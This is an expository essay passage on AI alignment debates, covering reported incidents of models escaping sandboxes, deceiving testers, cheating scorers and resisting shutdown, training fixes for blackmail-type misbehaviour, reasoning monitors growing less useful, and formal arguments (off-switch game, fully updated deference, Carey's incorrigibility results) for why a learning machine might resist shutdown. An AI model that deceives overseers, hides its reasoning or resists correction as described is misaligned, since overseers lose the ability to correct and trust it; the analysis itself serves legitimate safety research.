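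Some of this has happened outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

According to Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026), LeCun blames leaky sandboxes for such incidents. He is partly right. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three break-ins by Claude models partly to poor operational security, since a misconfigured test environment had let them onto the internet. But it also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". A fourth incident involved no leak. AISI had deliberately given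 Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. In all four cases, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could see what they could do.

In tests with fictional scenarios, models from several companies have also sometimes resisted being shut down.

The most striking case was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026 as a big improvement at working without human help, but cancelled on 28 September. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Cross (2026) reported in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within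 scope, acting only with authorisation and reporting what it had done.

Both sides can cite this case. OpenAI found the fault before release and cancelled a launch because of it, which is how LeCun and Pinker said engineers would behave. But the fault included deceiving the testers, who can only count the attempts they caught. By mid-November OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. Either the company fixed most of the problem within weeks, or the two sets of tests measure different things.

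The claim that an intelligent machine wouldn't misread people has therefore held up fairly well, but the reassurance Mitchell drew from it has not. If restraint comes with intelligence, cheating should fall as models become more capable, even when developers do nothing to discourage it. We can't tell from published cheating rates whether this happens, because companies change a model's abilities and its safety training at the same time. A developer could test this by keeping the safety training the same across several generations of models.

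### Do these systems have a fixed objective?

Russell still explains the danger using the standard model, as he did when commenting on the withdrawal in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). Language models don't quite fit it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* explains that developers train a model first to predict text, then to answer questions, and then to act in the world, mostly on programming and office work. Each stage has its own score, none of which describes a state of the world that the finished model should bring about. Training strengthens whatever habits score well. The model might learn to do what the user meant or to get past the checker, and nobody can tell which by reading the scoring rule.

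The training process fits the standard model well, because people choose a score that stands in for what they want but leaves things out. The file-deleting agent fits too, since its instructions about freeing up space didn't cover everything that mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol differs because it broke a rule that was in its instructions. AISI's results therefore point to a problem beyond incomplete objectives, since a machine may also give too little weight to what people do write down.

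In 2019, LeCun argued that engineers can edit a machine's objective directly. Language models weaken that point because no line of their code contains their objective. Engineers have to change the training and then test whether the behaviour has changed.

### Can training correct the fault?

Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and on average it did so 22% of the time. They then gave it different kinds of extra training, with the amount measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

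| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with the AI explaining its values | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of those explained cases | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect until the examples included reasons. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma worked just as well as the largest set of explained examples, with 28 times less data, even though the AI never faced the dilemma itself. It also did better on a broader test for misbehaviour. This is good evidence for LeCun's view, because it shows that a correction can carry over to situations quite unlike those in training.

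However, the method depends on its last step, in which Claude compared each piece of advice with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and rewrote the advice to match. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

Their results also show that a correction can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on cases like those in the blackmail test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. Yet in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on such cases.

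LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it didn't carry over when the model could use tools and act.

Anthropic's own researchers remain cautious. Jack Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of its models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) also mentions attempts by Claude and other systems to cover up disallowed actions. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

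An example shows why cover-ups matter so much for LeCun's claim. Suppose Harriet trains Robbie to clean by giving him 1 point whenever the floor passes her inspection. Honest cleaning passes 70% of the time, so it scores 0.7 on average. Sweeping the dust under the rug passes unless she lifts the rug, which she does one time in five, so it scores 0.8. Training will therefore push Robbie towards sweeping dust under the rug, even if she has told him not to.

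Harriet now takes off a point whenever she catches Robbie hiding dust. Hiding it then scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, less than honest cleaning, so training corrects the fault, as LeCun would predict. But if Robbie gets better at hiding dust and she catches him only one time in ten, hiding it scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the cheating comes back. With these numbers, the correction works only if she catches him more than 15% of the time.

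Developers may be finding it harder to catch their models misbehaving. They rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team is working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

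To settle LeCun's claim, a developer would have to correct a fault and then let outsiders look for it in situations the training never covered. The correction would have to last through several generations of more capable models, including ones that can tell when someone is testing them. So far, training has corrected many of the faults people found.

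## Whether deference survives once the machine has learned enough

Finding a fault is only useful if the machine lets people fix it. Russell's answer was to keep the machine uncertain about what people want. In the off-switch game, Robbie leaves the switch alone because Harriet knows something about his plan that he doesn't. But Robbie is also supposed to learn, and several researchers who share Russell's fears have asked whether he would still defer once Harriet has nothing left to teach him.

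Suppose that in the earlier hotel booking example, Robbie's estimate of what the booking is worth to Harriet always averages 15, but the range of values he considers possible narrows as he gets to know her.

| Range of values Robbie considers possible | Value of acting | Value of waiting if Harriet is never wrong | Error rate above which Robbie won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| −35 to 65 | 15 | 21.1 | 22% |
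| −15 to 45 | 15 | 16.9 | 10% |
| −5 to 35 | 15 | 15.3 | 2% |
| 5 to 25 | 15 | 15 | 0% |

In the last row, Robbie still doesn't know how much the hotel is worth, but he knows its value is positive, so her answer can't improve his decision. If she wrongly refuses even 1% of the time, waiting is worth only 14.85, so he books without asking. Robbie's reason to defer can therefore disappear while he is still quite uncertain about the hotel's value.

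### The sixth option

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the problem of fully updated deference. He wanted machines to be *corrigible*, meaning that they accept correction and shutdown even when their design is flawed. His Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* opens with the argument that uncertainty would achieve this.

A machine thinks that one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ or U₃, is the right one, and no single outcome does well on all three. It also believes that people, left to themselves, would do fairly well by whichever is right. It starts pursuing U₁, sees people heading for the off switch, and concludes that the answer must be U₂ or U₃, with equal probability. It could carry on with U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, pursue a compromise, or shut down. Shutting down beats the compromise when

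½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

where c is the best compromise the machine can find, and v₂ and v₃ are what people would bring about if U₂ or U₃ were right. People can be much less capable than the machine and still win this comparison, because they would be working towards the right target.

Yudkowsky then adds a sixth option, which is to avoid shutdown, learn from people which function is right, and pursue that one. With some invented scores out of 100, the choice looks like this:

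| Option | Score if U₂ is right | Score if U₃ is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Compromise | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Shut down | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn, then act | 95 | 95 | 95 |

A machine that can foresee that it will know the answer later has a reason to resist shutdown even before it finishes learning. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be as hard to correct as one that had its final objective from the start. He allows for exceptions, such as when the machine's objective is so close to the right one that a fight would lose more than it gained.

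Making the machine believe that it can't learn which function is right by watching people wouldn't preserve its deference, because it defers only if it thinks people act differently depending on which function is right. Yudkowsky thinks the machine would need a much stranger belief, that its reasoning about its goal will be wrong even after it has allowed for the error. He compares this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells someone in Damascus that they will choose the wrong city whether they stay or flee to Aleppo. He offers the idea as a direction for research and doesn't claim to have a solution.

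Scott Alexander turned the argument into a sketch in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). A machine wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. People try to shut it down, arguing that it can't be sure of the colour and that, if it allows this, they will fill the universe with good things, many of them in the right colour. The machine asks what their favourite colour is, and they say red, so it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

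Alexander admits he chose an outrageous example but says the same reasoning applies to a machine whose final idea of human preferences is off by 1% or 0.1%.

### Two reasons to stop asking

Suppose Robbie has narrowed the hotel's value to between 5 and 25. Harriet says no, and he books it anyway. Whether that is a disaster depends on how he became so sure.

Robbie is well specified if his starting beliefs included Harriet's real preferences and he has the right model of her mistakes. In that case, the hotel is probably worth about 15 to her, her refusal was a slip, and she is better off because he ignored it.

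If Robbie's model is misspecified, it may leave out something that matters to Harriet. Suppose she is allergic to feather pillows, so the booking is worth −30 to her, but none of the possibilities on Robbie's list involves pillows. Every possibility on the list makes the hotel good for her, so he treats her refusal as a mistake. If he thinks she makes mistakes at a fixed rate, a refusal is equally unlikely under every possibility, so their probabilities stay the same no matter how many times she refuses.

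Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who trained at the Berkeley centre, thinks the first case is harmless. Good parents don't act on a toddler's angry wish that they were dead. Shah also expects a well-specified machine to be very patient about learning. If it had a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand of them on one question would take only a millionth of its time. That would be worthwhile if the answer had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything the machine does.

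Shah doesn't claim that designers know how to get the specification right. He calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want" and accepts that a slightly wrong model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences might lead to catastrophe. But he isn't sure such an error would easily produce a machine that is fine with murder, because there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered.

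### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

Russell had three objections to Alexander's article, and Alexander added them to it with Yudkowsky's answers.

Russell first responded to the claim that nobody knows how to make an AI play an assistance game. He said this was true only of deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. AlphaZero, for example, already uses old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky granted that people can train a program to pursue a clear goal in a clearly defined artificial world, but said they don't know how to make it pursue real paperclips rather than a webcam's picture of them.

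Alexander had also argued that assistance games just "kicked the can up a meta-level", because designers still have to get the rules for inferring preferences right first time. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he thought this was progress only towards a machine that people would never need to stop, because a machine with the wrong rule wouldn't let them correct it.

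Russell's third objection was that the machine would let people switch it off after all. It would start with a weak prior and converge gradually, meanwhile acting cautiously and asking permission. He applied the off-switch theorem to the sixth option by treating "do nothing, keep observing" as the machine's plan. If that plan is guaranteed to be harmless, he asked, "what's the issue?" If people might object to it, perhaps because the machine is blocking the train tracks, the machine should tell them the plan and wait.

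Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. The machine can foresee this and will defend itself until then.

Russell thought that MIRI's argument misunderstood the proposal. He replied that a machine could become certain of such a terrible objective only if its prior gave zero probability to everything except people wanting the universe tiled with paperclips in one of three colours. This is a good reply to Alexander's sketch but a weaker one to the feather pillows, because a designer can leave something out without putting in anything absurd. Russell's rule that no possible preference should start at zero probability helps with the list of preferences, but Robbie also needs the right model of how Harriet's preferences affect what she does.

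Russell then considered a prior that leaves out the truth but includes something 0.1% different, meaning that people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value. He said this would probably be far better than anything they could achieve by themselves. Yudkowsky answered that any rule anyone knows how to write would end up far from human values, and that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about. He added that even a perfect rule would solve a different problem, since people still couldn't edit it once the machine was running.

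Russell's 99.9% is true by definition, so the question is whether a small error in the machine's objective leads to a small loss. It does if the error is small everywhere. If the machine scores every possible outcome to within δ of its true value, it overrates the outcome it scores highest by at most δ and underrates the best one by at most δ, so choosing the wrong one loses at most 2δ in value. But errors that are small in familiar situations can be much larger elsewhere. Robbie's vacuuming objective left out noise, so it was off by 1 point at speed 1 and by 100 at speed 10, and Robbie chose the speed where the error was largest.

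Alexander thought the two men's disagreement depended on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing could correct. He didn't try to decide which of them was right.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Russell and his Berkeley colleagues had studied this five years earlier. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives an order at every step and a robot that decides whether to follow it. They have the same objective, but only the person knows how much each feature of an action matters, so the robot has to learn this from the orders.

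"Should Robots be Obedient?" defines a robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward the person can expect compared with a robot that always obeys. If the robot has the right model, its advantage is never negative on average. It obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are best for the person. This behavior is fully updated deference, which the paper presents as a benefit.

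The results changed when Milli and colleagues gave the robot the wrong features. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a robot missing some features disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than one with the right features, but still did better than one that obeyed blindly. The researchers therefore recommended giving robots too many features rather than too few.

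They also proposed a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether its best estimate of the person's preferences from that order alone would lead it to do the same thing. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass. If it often fails, it is probably missing features and should keep obeying. In the simulations, the test helped robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others.

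In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a paper supported by MIRI, Carey (2017) showed how the test could fail. Suppose a robot sees a good action and a bad one as the same action. It passes the test by correctly predicting that the person will choose that action every time. Then it takes over and always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to shut down.

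Carey's main example is about a programming error. Robbie can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan. The risky plan is worth 2 to half of all possible Harriets and −50 to the other half. There is a 10% chance that a sign in Robbie's code is wrong, so that he thinks the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54. A faulty Robbie therefore always picks the risky plan, whatever Harriet says. Even if her orders are perfect, the average result is

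0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

An off switch doesn't help Harriet if Robbie decides whether to obey it, because the faulty Robbie sees no reason to. If designers hard-code him to obey it, Harriet can order the safe plan and shut him down whenever he starts the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. But if he can avoid the places where the switch works, the expected loss returns.

Carey also tried rewarding Robbie for shutting down. A large reward makes him shut down even when his code is correct, so he is useless. A reward equal to what he would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the switch would leave him slightly worse off, but fails if it would leave him slightly better off.

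The off-switch theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct given the evidence. Carey objects that an off switch is meant for emergencies in which other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on them. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes Carey's dispute with Milli and colleagues as one over whether disobedience is a feature or a bug. It can be both, since a robot may be equally confident whether it disobeys for good reasons or because of a fault. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) identified conditions under which a machine in an assistance game would obey shutdown instructions. Among other things, the machine has to know what the person values, and the person must not ask for an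 unnecessary shutdown. They warn that a machine in an assistance game can often fail to be safely controllable through such instructions.

### Even a machine with the right aim may not wait

The off-switch theorem also assumes that the game is played only once. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, considered a game that continues. Suppose Robbie will choose Harriet's dinner on 100 evenings. He suggests one restaurant, and she tells him to switch off. He thinks there is a 50% chance that another restaurant would be worth 10 to her each evening. If he stays on, skips that evening and asks about the other restaurant the next day, he can expect 0.5 × 10 × 99 = 495. Shutting down is worth nothing, so he stays on.

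Freedman and Gleave's simple remedy is to let Harriet say "wait" as well as "switch off". If she is rational, she will say "wait" whenever Robbie might still be useful, so when she says "switch off" he has no reason to refuse. This supports Russell's third objection, at least for a rational Harriet. But people find long plans hard to judge, and a robot that asked about every small step would be unbearable. Freedman and Gleave noticed that the disobedient robots in their examples usually paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to go ahead with the plan Harriet had rejected. A commenter on their post argued that the real danger was a wrong model of people, and Freedman and Gleave agreed that this was a severe problem.

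The theorem also assumes that Harriet knows everything Robbie knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, dropped that assumption. In one of their examples, Harriet wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only Robbie knows whether the code he has is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

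| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If Robbie always asks, Harriet has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, saying yes would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it would be worth 2, so she agrees. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Suppose Robbie runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Harriet refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, as before. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, because they gain the 3 that she would have turned down. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the pair can do. Robbie therefore does best by sometimes denying Harriet the chance to stop him, even though she is perfectly rational and he wants exactly what she wants.

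Giving Harriet more information can make Robbie ask her less. In a variant of the example, she may have version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is one of two new types, A or B. When she can see only the first digit of the version number, Robbie does best to ask about both types, for an average payoff of 1. When she can see the full number, he does best to run type A without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. On version 1.1, type B gains her 3 and type A loses her 2. If he still asked about both types, she would say yes on version 1.1, which is right for B but wrong for A, so he stops asking about A.

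If Robbie could tell Harriet everything he saw, she could make every decision herself with no loss. A very capable machine might know far too much to tell her. Garber and colleagues prove that letting the machine send a few more messages can also make it defer less. In one family of examples, a single extra message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

Harriet scores higher in these games when Robbie doesn't ask. Garber and colleagues warn that the scores may not capture everything she cares about, and they don't know how often such situations arise in real life. Still, the results undermine the idea that only a machine with a bad objective would have a reason to avoid shutdown.

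### Opinion at the Berkeley centre

In 2022 Lawrence Chan, a doctoral student at the centre whose advisers included Russell, responded to Alexander's article. Speaking only for himself, he said his view was much closer to Yudkowsky's than to Russell's. He argued that an assistance game leaves little room for error and fails when designers get the prior or the learning rule wrong, which is when people most need the machine to shut down.

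Chan estimated that fewer than half of the centre's members focused on the risks of very advanced AI, and that perhaps a quarter of those worked on assistance games, which is at most about one member in eight. He also said that in another graduate student's informal survey, two-thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. Chan didn't say how many people had answered or what the question was, so the figure is only a rough indication, but it suggests that Russell's own centre was far from united behind his answer. Chan added that the two sides were often talking past each other, and that Russell's actual views were more nuanced than the exchange suggested.

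### Deference without uncertainty

Some recent proposals build deference in directly instead of expecting it to follow from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a machine five separate aims in strict order of priority: deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. No amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. A Robbie built this way would keep asking about the hotel even when he was sure it was worth between 5 and 25 and expected Harriet to be wrong 1% of the time. She would lose an average of 0.15 per booking, which is small compared with the benefit of being able to stop him when he has forgotten about the pillows.

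Nayebi proves that such a machine is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game, and extends the guarantee to longer tasks in which the machine learns each aim with a small error. In a workshop version, Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as an alternative to specifying all of human morality. Designers still have to specify deference correctly, but that should be much easier than specifying everything Harriet wants.

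*Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a way to modify nearly any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts updates. The machine predicts how much reward it would get if it could reject an update without penalty, so it gains nothing by trying to avoid one. A small bonus for accepting updates then gives it a reason to accept them. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum post on the same proposal, reports preliminary evidence from simple grid-world simulations. Carey's examples suggest a harder test, in which the machine gains slightly by dismantling the channel that delivers updates.

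Others still think Russell's approach requires as much as anyone can reasonably expect. Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) explains why engineers who improve AI by trial and error need corrigible machines, since other machines generally have a reason to interfere. One defender of the uncertainty approach replied that permanent deference is impossible for a rational learner, because it will eventually know at least as much about what people value as it could learn from their corrections. This is again Shah's harmless case, which depends on the learner having started with the right model.

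A mathematical proof could settle part of this. It would start from a prior and a model of human behaviour that designers can write down in practice, and show how much people could lose if the truth lay outside them. If that loss stayed small however capable the machine became, Russell's 99.9% would rest on more than a definition.

Researchers could also build a learning assistant, deliberately leave out something its users care about, and let it learn for a long time. The users would then order it to shut down because of the missing preference. Russell would expect a sensibly broad prior to keep the assistant obedient, while Yudkowsky would expect the assistant to obey early on and resist once it had little left to learn. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with more capable assistants, including some that can foresee how much they will eventually know, because Yudkowsky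 expects those to resist from the start.

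## Whether behaviour reveals what people want

Robbie can end up with the wrong model of Harriet because many different preferences can explain the same behaviour. This is a problem for Russell's third principle, which makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about preferences. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with noticing the problem in 1998. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng worked out the full set of reward functions that would make a given way of behaving the best one (Ng and Russell, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, 2000).

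Some rewards in that set are useless. A reward of zero everywhere makes all of Harriet's actions equally good, so it fits whatever she does, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Others are sensible but very different from each other. When Harriet clears the table, one trip scores 9 minus a fifth of the penalty for a broken plate, and two trips score 8, so two trips are best whenever the penalty is more than 5. If she always makes two trips, Robbie can't tell whether the penalty is 6 or 6,000.

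### How mistakes help

Ng and Russell assumed that the person behaves perfectly. In the usual model of a fallible person, the chance that she chooses an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is what the option is worth to her and β is how reliably she chooses. (This reverses the meaning of β in the off-switch game, where it measured unreliability.) At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfection.

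Harriet's mistakes give Robbie information he wouldn't get if she always chose perfectly. With β = 1, she makes two trips 55% of the time if her loss from a broken plate is 6, and 95% of the time if it is 20. He can estimate how much she minds a broken plate from how often she makes two trips.

Some biases also help reveal what people want. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible sets of preferences. A robot watched each driver and tried to infer the true set, knowing exactly how far ahead the driver planned. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the preferences were, so the robot gave the true set a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and the robot typically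 gave the true set a probability of about 50%.

Robbie doesn't know that kind of thing about Harriet. Suppose she picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. Three explanations fit equally well:

| β | What Harriet prefers | How often she picks tea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea, by 1 | 73% |
| 2 | Tea, by 0.5 | 73% |
| −1 | Coffee, by 1 | 73% |

Her choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value, and that product is 1 in every row. The first two rows at least agree on which drink to make. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, assuming the wrong value of β leaves the ranking of all possible plans intact, as long as the assumed value is positive. A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no error. Even a positive β causes trouble if Harriet is more careful about some things than others. If she chooses her doctor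 with care and her drinks half asleep, Robbie can't tell how much she cares about one compared with the other.

In the third row, Harriet tends to choose the option she likes less. This theory is implausible for hot drinks, though less so for a smoker who wants to quit. Watching Harriet choose tea for another year wouldn't rule the theory out.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this doesn't work here. They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases. Three absurd pairs fit anything Harriet does:

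- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does, and her planner always picks the highest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for whatever she actually does, and her planner always picks the lowest.
- Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner ignores it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward function produces Harriet's behaviour, so any pair that fits must contain a description of that behaviour and cannot be much shorter than the description. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines of code to that description, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing a sensible pair, so that Harriet wants the opposite of what she really wants and always plans badly, also takes only a few extra symbols.

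They argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer. It would have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number, like the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what that person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine.

More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the machine can predict Harriet perfectly. The result depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has managed to define. More importantly, it rules out learning preferences only when the machine makes no assumptions about what a mistake looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions *normative*, and infer that people must share some of them because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

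People can easily agree that Harriet doesn't always do the opposite of what she wants, but they find it harder to agree about ordinary cases. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

### Russell's answer

Russell wants machines to use what psychologists know about how people think. His example is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. Some of Lee's moves guaranteed defeat, but a machine should conclude that he wanted to win and couldn't calculate far enough ahead, not that he wanted to lose.

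Russell's definition of behaviour also covers speech and inaction. If Harriet says she prefers tea, the third row of the table looks much less likely. But this works only if Robbie assumes that people usually mean what they say, since someone who always chose the opposite of what she wanted might say the same thing. Almost any designer would accept this modest assumption, but Robbie can't learn it from behaviour alone. The third principle therefore goes too far in calling behaviour the "ultimate source" of information about preferences, because designers must also supply some account of human error before Robbie can infer preferences from behaviour.

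Inaction is particularly easy to misread. Harriet may leave the coffee alone because she dislikes it or because the tin is empty. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied robots that were wrong about which options a person had. Their study showed that this mistake can sometimes be catastrophic, according to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

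Machines could also learn people's biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 but, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties.

### The paperclip at the weekend

Even if Harriet never made a mistake, Robbie would need to know which patterns to look for in her behaviour. If she values a paperclip at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays, he can learn this only if his prior allows for the value to change with the day.

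Suppose Robbie considers three patterns. The value may be the same every day, it may differ between weekends and weekdays, or each day of the week may have its own value. Every separate value is equally likely to be 80 or 12 cents. He sees 80 cents on Saturday and Sunday, then 12 cents on Monday.

| Robbie's prior | After Sunday, chance of 80 cents on Monday | After Monday, chance of 12 cents on Tuesday |
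|---|---|---|
| 90% same every day, 9% weekend pattern, 1% separate days | 95% | 97% |
| Certain that every day is separate | 50% | 50% |
| Certain that the value never changes | 100% | No prediction, because Monday was impossible |

The first Robbie makes one mistake and recovers at once. But someone had to give him the 9% figure, and he was given no pattern in which the value depends on the weather.

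Language models may be able to suggest such patterns. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume she wanted small classes rather than a university that comes earlier in the alphabet, but a standard statistical method treats every difference between the two universities as an equally plausible reason.

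Researchers asked a language model to list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense them into ten dimensions, such as privacy or respect for tradition. A simpler program used 20 of each person's choices to estimate how much that person cared about each dimension. In experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. The ten dimensions predicted people's other choices more accurately than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films.

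Wojtowicz and colleagues also let some people approve or delete the program's conclusions about them. This raised accuracy by another 4.5 points on the dilemmas but did not improve it for films, even though people clearly preferred the film summaries that used their corrections. A person's approval of a description of their tastes is therefore weak evidence that the description is accurate.

Other researchers combine language models with explicit probabilities, which is closer to how Russell describes Robbie. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates possible preferences for someone looking for a restaurant and estimates how likely each move would be under each preference. The system then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to infer how likely each preference is. The system in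 *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) learns from conversation and keeps a set of possible goals in plain language, with a probability for each.

This is real progress on the prior, but not on the problem of irrationality. A Harriet who likes tea and a Harriet who prefers coffee but perversely avoids it will make the same choices next week, so a program can predict both perfectly without identifying which one it is serving.

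Language models might supply the missing account of human error as well, since they were trained on a great deal of psychology. The early evidence is discouraging. When researchers used models such as GPT-4 in place of people in business experiments, the models made more rational decisions than people did, according to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025). In one forecasting task, the right response to a surprising figure was to ignore it. People shifted their forecasts by 59% of the surprise, and every model shifted less. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that models' overall choices resembled people's, but that the models made them by giving too much weight to recent events. These models are now old, and newer ones may imitate people better.

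### How wrong can the model of Harriet be?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human error, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that it may not be. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all plans identically, to 1. They prove that a machine that is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future can infer a reward function at a distance of 0.5 from the true one.

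For example, Robbie might believe that Harriet values a reward tomorrow 0.9 times as much as one today. A chore that costs her 9 today and brings her 10 tomorrow is then worth −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, and so is one that costs 9,000 and brings 10,000. If he is right about the factor, she is indifferent in both cases, so he can't tell from her behaviour which figures are correct. But if the factor is actually 0.91, the small chore is worth 0.1 and the large one is worth 100. An error of 0.01 in the factor can therefore produce an error of 100 in the value of the chore, and larger figures would produce a larger error.

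Robbie could avoid this by ruling out such enormous figures in advance. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might help, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true one, which is the problem of the prior again.

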